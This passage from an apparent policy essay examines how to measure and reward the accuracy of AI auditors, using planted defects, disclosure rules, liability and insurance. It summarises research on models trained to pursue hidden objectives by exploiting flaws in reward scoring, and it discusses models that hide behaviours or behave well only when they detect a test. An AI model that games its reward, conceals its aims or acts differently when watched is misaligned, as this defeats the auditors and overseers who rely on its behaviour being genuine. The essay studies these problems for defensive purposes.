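A back-checker may also have the same blind spots as the auditor, especially if both use AI to do the checking. Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, borrow a formula for this from reliability engineering. If each checker misses a share *p* of defects, and the correlation between their misses is *ρ*, the chance that both miss a defect is

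$$p^2+\rho\,p(1-p)$$

If the auditor and back-checker each miss 20% of defects (*p* = 20%) and their errors are uncorrelated, 4% of defects get past both. With a correlation of 0.5, 12% do. The back-checker then catches only 40% of the defects that the auditor missed, instead of 80%, and the penalty in the example has to double to 1.25 million. Hiring more checkers that run on similar models has limited benefit, because at a correlation of 0.5 any number of them is worth at most two independent opinions. A better back-checker would use a different model and have people redo the most important checks.

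### Planting defects to test the auditor

Disasters are too rare to show which auditors are accurate. Suppose an auditor examines 20 systems a year, one in ten has a serious defect, and 5% of missed defects lead to a public disaster. If she catches 60% of the defects, a system she approved will cause a disaster about once every 25 years. If she catches only 10%, this will happen about once every 11 years, so she could easily work for a decade without a visible failure.

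A tester can estimate an auditor's sensitivity, the share of defects she finds, by putting known defects into copies of a system and counting how many she catches. An auditor who finds 12 of 20 has an estimated sensitivity of 60%, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 36% to 81%. For another who finds 16 of 20, the interval is about 56% to 94%, so 20 defects are too few to tell reliably which auditor is better. With 60 found out of 100, the interval narrows to about 50% to 70%. These figures assume that the defects are a fair sample of the kind that matter and that finding one doesn't help the auditor find the next.

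Anthropic ran an early exercise of this kind in 2025, which Marks, Treutlein and colleagues described in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to pursue a hidden aim: exploiting supposed flaws in the software that scores models' answers during training. For instance, it added chocolate to recipes where it did not belong, because it had learnt that the software gave such recipes higher scores. Four teams then looked for the problem without being told what it was. The three teams that could study the model's internal workings and training data found the hidden aim, but the team that could only send the model messages did not. This suggests that access matters, but one defect and four teams are too few to estimate reliably what share of defects any team would find.

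Later work used more models and mostly tested AI auditors. In July 2025, Anthropic reported that an AI agent solved the same puzzle in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when another agent pooled the findings of many parallel investigations. AuditBench, a benchmark released in 2026, has 56 models with 14 kinds of hidden behaviour between them, which the models don't admit to when asked. Audit firms could take a similar test.

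The main obstacle is cost. Twenty full audits at the lowest assurance level would cost at least $6 million, which no small evaluator could pay. Giving auditors a few days with each model in a shared, prepared set would be much cheaper, but it would leave part of their job untested, such as noticing that a company had ignored its own release procedure. A tester could check for that skill by planting a false entry in a copy of the company's decision records.

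Auditors who know they are being tested may also try harder than usual. Some forensic laboratories therefore slip simulated cases into examiners' routine work, and the pooled-fund plan suggests doing the same with AI evaluators where feasible. This would be difficult inside a frontier developer, because someone at the company would have to help plant the defect without warning the auditor and keep the faulty copy from reaching customers.

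An auditor could also become good at finding planted defects without getting better at finding real ones. In AuditBench, success depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model, and behaviours taught through invented documents were easier to find than those taught through examples. Several independent teams should therefore plant defects using different methods, and retire each defect after use. They could also include real defects that a developer had found in an old model and not yet made public. The tests should be kept secret from models as well as auditors. *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* (Manheim, Martin and colleagues, 2024) warns that models trained on recent public data may in effect "study for the test". The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has started a programme that evaluates models on blind datasets, according to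 PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*.

Models that recognise a test and behave well during it are a more serious problem, because an auditor who finds every crude planted defect may still miss theirs. Testers could include models that misbehave only when they see no sign of a test, and report auditors' scores on them separately. Even then, real models may hide their behaviour in ways that no tester has thought of. Scores are therefore better evidence of which auditor is more accurate than of what share of real defects each would find.

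### What to publish

To judge how demanding an audit was, a judge needs to know what the auditor could see and who chose her. Most reports leave this out. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Yang et al., 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports on AI models, some by developers and some by outsiders, from 0 (no information) to 2 (full information). The reports averaged 1.25 on what the evaluators had tested, 0.35 on their access and resources, and 0.15 on how the company had selected and paid them. Seventeen of the 20 disclosed nothing about selection and payment. Developers reporting their own tests have less to explain about selection, so including their reports partly accounts for the low score.

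OpenAI's *Helping build shared standards for advanced AI* lists what evaluators increasingly need to disclose, including the system they tested, its access to tools, the methods they used to draw out its abilities and the checks they made on the results. These disclosures all concern the test, but the auditor's contract matters just as much. Manheim and colleagues argue that auditors' confidentiality agreements should be public, so that readers know what an auditor is not allowed to tell them. They add that auditors would struggle to get a developer to agree to this on their own, which is a reason for a standards body to require it.

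Publishing an audit's plan before the work starts would make it harder for an auditor to quietly drop a test that went badly, or for a developer to hire two evaluators and mention only the favorable one. Some assessors already fix part of their method in advance. UMass Chan Medical School's assessors of clinical AI lock the medical scenarios and scoring rules before they look at a system's answers, according to its *Independence and Safeguards*. The applicant can correct facts but has no control over the ratings.

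Developers can reasonably object that a full report may help attackers or competitors. The pooled-fund plan would therefore give the complete report only to the company, the oversight body, and any regulator or court that needed it. The public would get a standard statement of what the auditor examined, the result and its limits. Technology may eventually allow more access at less risk. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have tried secure hardware that lets evaluators test a model while protecting each side's secrets, though only on small systems not in commercial use.

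Buyers of AI systems also depend on the vendor for much of the information an auditor needs. When Michigan's state auditor wanted data about the state unemployment agency's software, the agency had to rely on its outside developer and failed to supply complete and timely data. An employer or hospital that pays for a good audit may get a poor one for the same reason, unless the vendor has a duty to cooperate with the auditor.

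### Making companies respond

An accurate audit prevents harm only if someone acts on it. Under the pooled-fund plan, a company would have a fixed period to repair a defect or dispute the finding. The evaluator would then test any repair and check whether it caused new problems. A panel of other evaluators would consider technical disputes, and anything unresolved would stay visible in the record.

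As the earlier model showed, a duty to fix known defects can give a company a reason not to learn about them. The market must therefore be designed so that a company gains nothing by limiting the search. The pooled-fund plan lets an evaluator conclude that there was too little evidence to judge. Brundage and colleagues would go further and have auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion when a company refuses access without good reason, as financial auditors sometimes do.

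Manheim and colleagues want auditors to report serious failures even if the company has fixed them. They compare this to finance, where an auditor who catches a company in a lie still reports it after the company corrects the figure. In their view, a company that builds an unsafe model and relies on the audit to catch the problem has already failed.

In the earlier example, companies would avoid auditors who embarrass them if every clean report gave the same protection. Publicity would deter them much less if protection matched the audit's sensitivity. Suppose that repairing a defect costs 20, the loss from blame is 100 and the public report of each repaired defect costs the company another 30. The accurate audit then has an expected cost of 4.6 before fees, compared with 8.6 for the weak one. Publicity would have to cost 80 per defect before the two audits were equally attractive. Auditors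 could therefore report repaired defects without driving away buyers, but only once the people assigning blame can distinguish accurate audits from weak ones.

### Liability and the defensive auditor

Making auditors pay for harm they should have prevented seems the simplest way to reward accuracy, but a failure can cause far more damage than an auditor could pay for. An incident that caused $1 billion in damage would cost more than 1,600 times a $600,000 audit fee. Brundage and colleagues expect auditors facing such liability to decline the most dangerous systems, which most need an outside check.

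An auditor who stays in business may protect herself by warning about everything. Suppose she loses $600,000 if she approves a system with a serious defect, but only $10,000 in goodwill if she warns about a sound one. She does better to warn whenever she thinks the chance of a defect is above 1.6%. If one system in ten has a defect, a clean test leaves the chance above 1.6% unless the test finds at least 85% of defects. An auditor whose test finds 60% of defects would therefore warn about every system she examined.

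Such warnings carry no information, but the radiology experiment suggests that ignoring one can still hurt the developer that bought the audit in court. The developer would have to spend money addressing a long list of remote possibilities or explain to a jury why it had not, so it might reasonably decide to avoid audits altogether.

Measuring false alarms would help. Testers could mix sound systems in with the faulty ones and publish both the share of defects an auditor finds and the share of sound systems she wrongly flags. An auditor who warned about everything would find all 20 planted defects but also wrongly flag all 20 sound systems.

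The law could also make auditors liable for their conduct instead of for every harm they fail to foresee. An auditor would owe heavy damages for reporting tests she never ran, but not for missing a subtle defect after running them properly. Currie and MacLeod found that doctors took more care in childbirth when their liability depended more on their own conduct, which gives some reason to expect this to work for auditors. Auditors might then run only the tests they had promised, so the promised tests would have to include some time for open-ended searching.

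Auditors also need protection from the companies they criticise. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) describes researchers who risk losing access or facing legal threats for probing AI models. Brundage and colleagues propose a safe harbour for auditors who act in good faith and follow accepted practice, but warn against leaving neither the auditor nor the developer liable. The federal draft goes further and would give verifiers immunity from lawsuits except for wilful misconduct. Only back-checks and the loss of future assignments would then deter carelessness.

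### Insurers as buyers

An insurer that has to pay when an AI system causes harm wants an accurate audit even if the developer does not. Suppose a policy pays up to $50 million and the AI system has a one in ten chance of having a defect that would lead to a full claim. If the developer repairs every defect the audit finds, replacing an audit that finds 10% of defects with one that finds 90% reduces expected claims by $4 million. The insurer should be willing to pay up to that much more for the better audit.

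Brundage and colleagues call insurers "natural principals for auditing services" but do not recommend any one way of paying for audits. Some of the authors have a stake in the idea. Two work at the AI Underwriting Company, which links insurance for AI agents to audits against its own standard. The company also helps fund AVERI, Miles Brundage's institute, according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*.

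Insurers have a financial reason to prevent only the harm they would have to pay for, so a policy's limit affects which tests they will buy. For example, if a defect has a one in a thousand chance of causing $10 billion in damage, a $200,000 test that would find it 80% of the time would prevent $8 million in expected damage. But if the policy's limit is $50 million, the test would save the insurer only $40,000 in expected claims, so the insurer would not buy it. Brundage and colleagues expect insurance to be most useful for the ordinary risks of using AI, and less useful for the uncertain risks of developing frontier models.

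Competition could weaken insurers' demands too. An insurer that wants more customers may accept a quick audit and raise the premium, especially while it has few past claims by which to judge the audit's worth. Published results from planted-defect tests would help it set premiums before it had more claims data.

### Legal credit that follows measured accuracy

Most proposals for legal protection give every approved certificate the same effect. For example, *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that developers who choose to be certified by licensed private bodies be protected from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of a model. If a criminal used a certified model to rob a bank, the bank could not sue the developer. The protection would not cover reckless or deceitful conduct, or harm from a model that escaped during the developer's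 own tests. Dean Ball was a fellow at Fathom, the sponsor of SB 813, when he wrote the paper.

Under Ball's main safeguard against lenient certifiers, if the government finds that a certifier has been negligent and revokes its licence, all the companies it certified lose their protection, including those that did nothing wrong. Each company therefore has a reason to avoid a lax certifier. But the government would probably discover the laxity only after a serious accident. It might also hesitate to punish a certifier that half the industry relied on, so companies could feel safest with the most popular one.

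Ball also suggests limiting the protection to smaller incidents, for example those causing less than $500 million in property damage. Developers would remain fully liable for the incidents that could harm other people most, though a developer might not have enough money to pay for a disaster.

Another approach is to let the legal weight of a clean report rise with the auditor's test results. To allow for luck, a court could use the lower end of the confidence interval for the auditor's detection rate instead of the estimated rate. Suppose a developer could lose $100 million from blame, a repair costs $20 million and the chance of a defect is one in ten. Two auditors each find 60% of the defects planted to test them, but one was tested on 20 defects and the other on 100. If a clean report removes a share of the loss equal to the lower end of the auditor's interval, the developer's expected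 cost is about $550,000 lower with the auditor tested on 100. Auditors would then have a commercial reason to submit to testing.

Courts are unlikely to apply such a formula, and they may not need to. A judge could let the jury hear that this auditor finds about 60% of planted defects and wrongly flags 10% of sound systems. In the radiology experiment, ordinary people took error rates into account when they had them. California's SB 813 already lets either side raise the fact of an audit, so a lawyer could try to introduce the auditor's record too.

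The credit should cover only what the tests covered. An auditor who is good at finding security flaws may be poor at detecting deception, so her score on security should not protect a developer accused of missing deception. The credit should also lapse when the system changes substantially. Brundage and colleagues propose certificates that expire automatically in such cases, although nobody has settled how large the change must be.

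### How the current proposals compare

The four assurance levels in Brundage and colleagues differ mainly in how much an auditor can see and how long she looks. At the first level, she spends a few weeks or months testing one system and takes the company's statements largely on trust. At the second, she spends months, interviews staff and repeats some of the company's own tests. At the third, she has several years and can examine anything, and someone other than the developer has to pay her. The fourth is meant to catch a company that is trying to deceive its auditors, through methods such as surprise inspections and rewards for whistleblowers. In January 2026, only the first level was achievable.

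More access should make an audit more sensitive, but nobody has measured by how much. Testers could find out by having similar teams look for the same planted defects with different levels of access, in a larger version of Anthropic's exercise. Brundage and colleagues propose measuring whether auditors given the same evidence reach similar conclusions. Agreement is easier to measure than accuracy, but auditors who agree can all be wrong.

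AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, calls for evaluators to disclose who they are, any financial dependence on the developer, the scope of their work and the limits on access and publication. Their pay must not depend on the results, and they must be free to choose their methods. Outsiders could use these disclosures to spot a weak audit, but two evaluators who both met the standard might differ greatly in what they find.

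Manheim and colleagues doubt that any fixed standard can keep up with AI. ChatGPT gained new underlying models, image recognition and image generation in less than a year, so an audit standard written for the original version would soon have been inadequate. They propose a permanent board that would keep revising methods, with participation from developers, regulators and people affected by AI. Such a board could also keep a secret stock of planted defects. But companies with a seat on the board would have a reason to favour tests they already pass.

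Ghanem and Al-Bander grade an audit's independence from 0 to 3 on each of three scales and use the lowest as the overall grade. The scales measure who controls the auditor, how much technology the auditor shares with the system, and how hard it would be to falsify the evidence. A separate firm that the developer pays gets 2 for control. If that firm checks an AI agent using a copy of the agent's own model, it gets 0 for shared technology, so the whole audit gets 0. Using assumed rather than measured values, they calculate that a conventional internal audit of an AI agent would find only 5.9% of the faults it could in principle detect. They also accept that a highly independent auditor can still ask the wrong questions.

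| Proposal | What it grades or requires | Who pays the auditor | How it tests accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Assurance levels (Brundage and colleagues) | Access, time and methods | Undecided, but not the developer at the third level | Compares auditors who see the same evidence |
| AEF-1 | Disclosure and working terms | Anyone, if pay doesn't depend on results | It doesn't |
| Standards board (Manheim and colleagues) | Methods that the board keeps revising | Left open | Left to the board |
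| Graded independence (Ghanem and Al-Bander) | Control, shared technology and evidence | Someone other than the audited company, for the top grade | Reports false alarms where known |
| Pooled fund | Evaluators' skills, methods and conduct | Companies, through compulsory fees | Hidden tests, repeat audits and reviews |
| Insurance-linked certification | The insurer's standard | The insurer or its customer | Claims, once there are enough |

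The pooled fund comes closest to rewarding accuracy, because evaluators would have to pass tests to get work. But all evaluators who passed would have the same status. If the pass mark were 50%, a developer that could choose between an evaluator who found 60% of planted defects and one who found 95% would have little reason to pick the better one.
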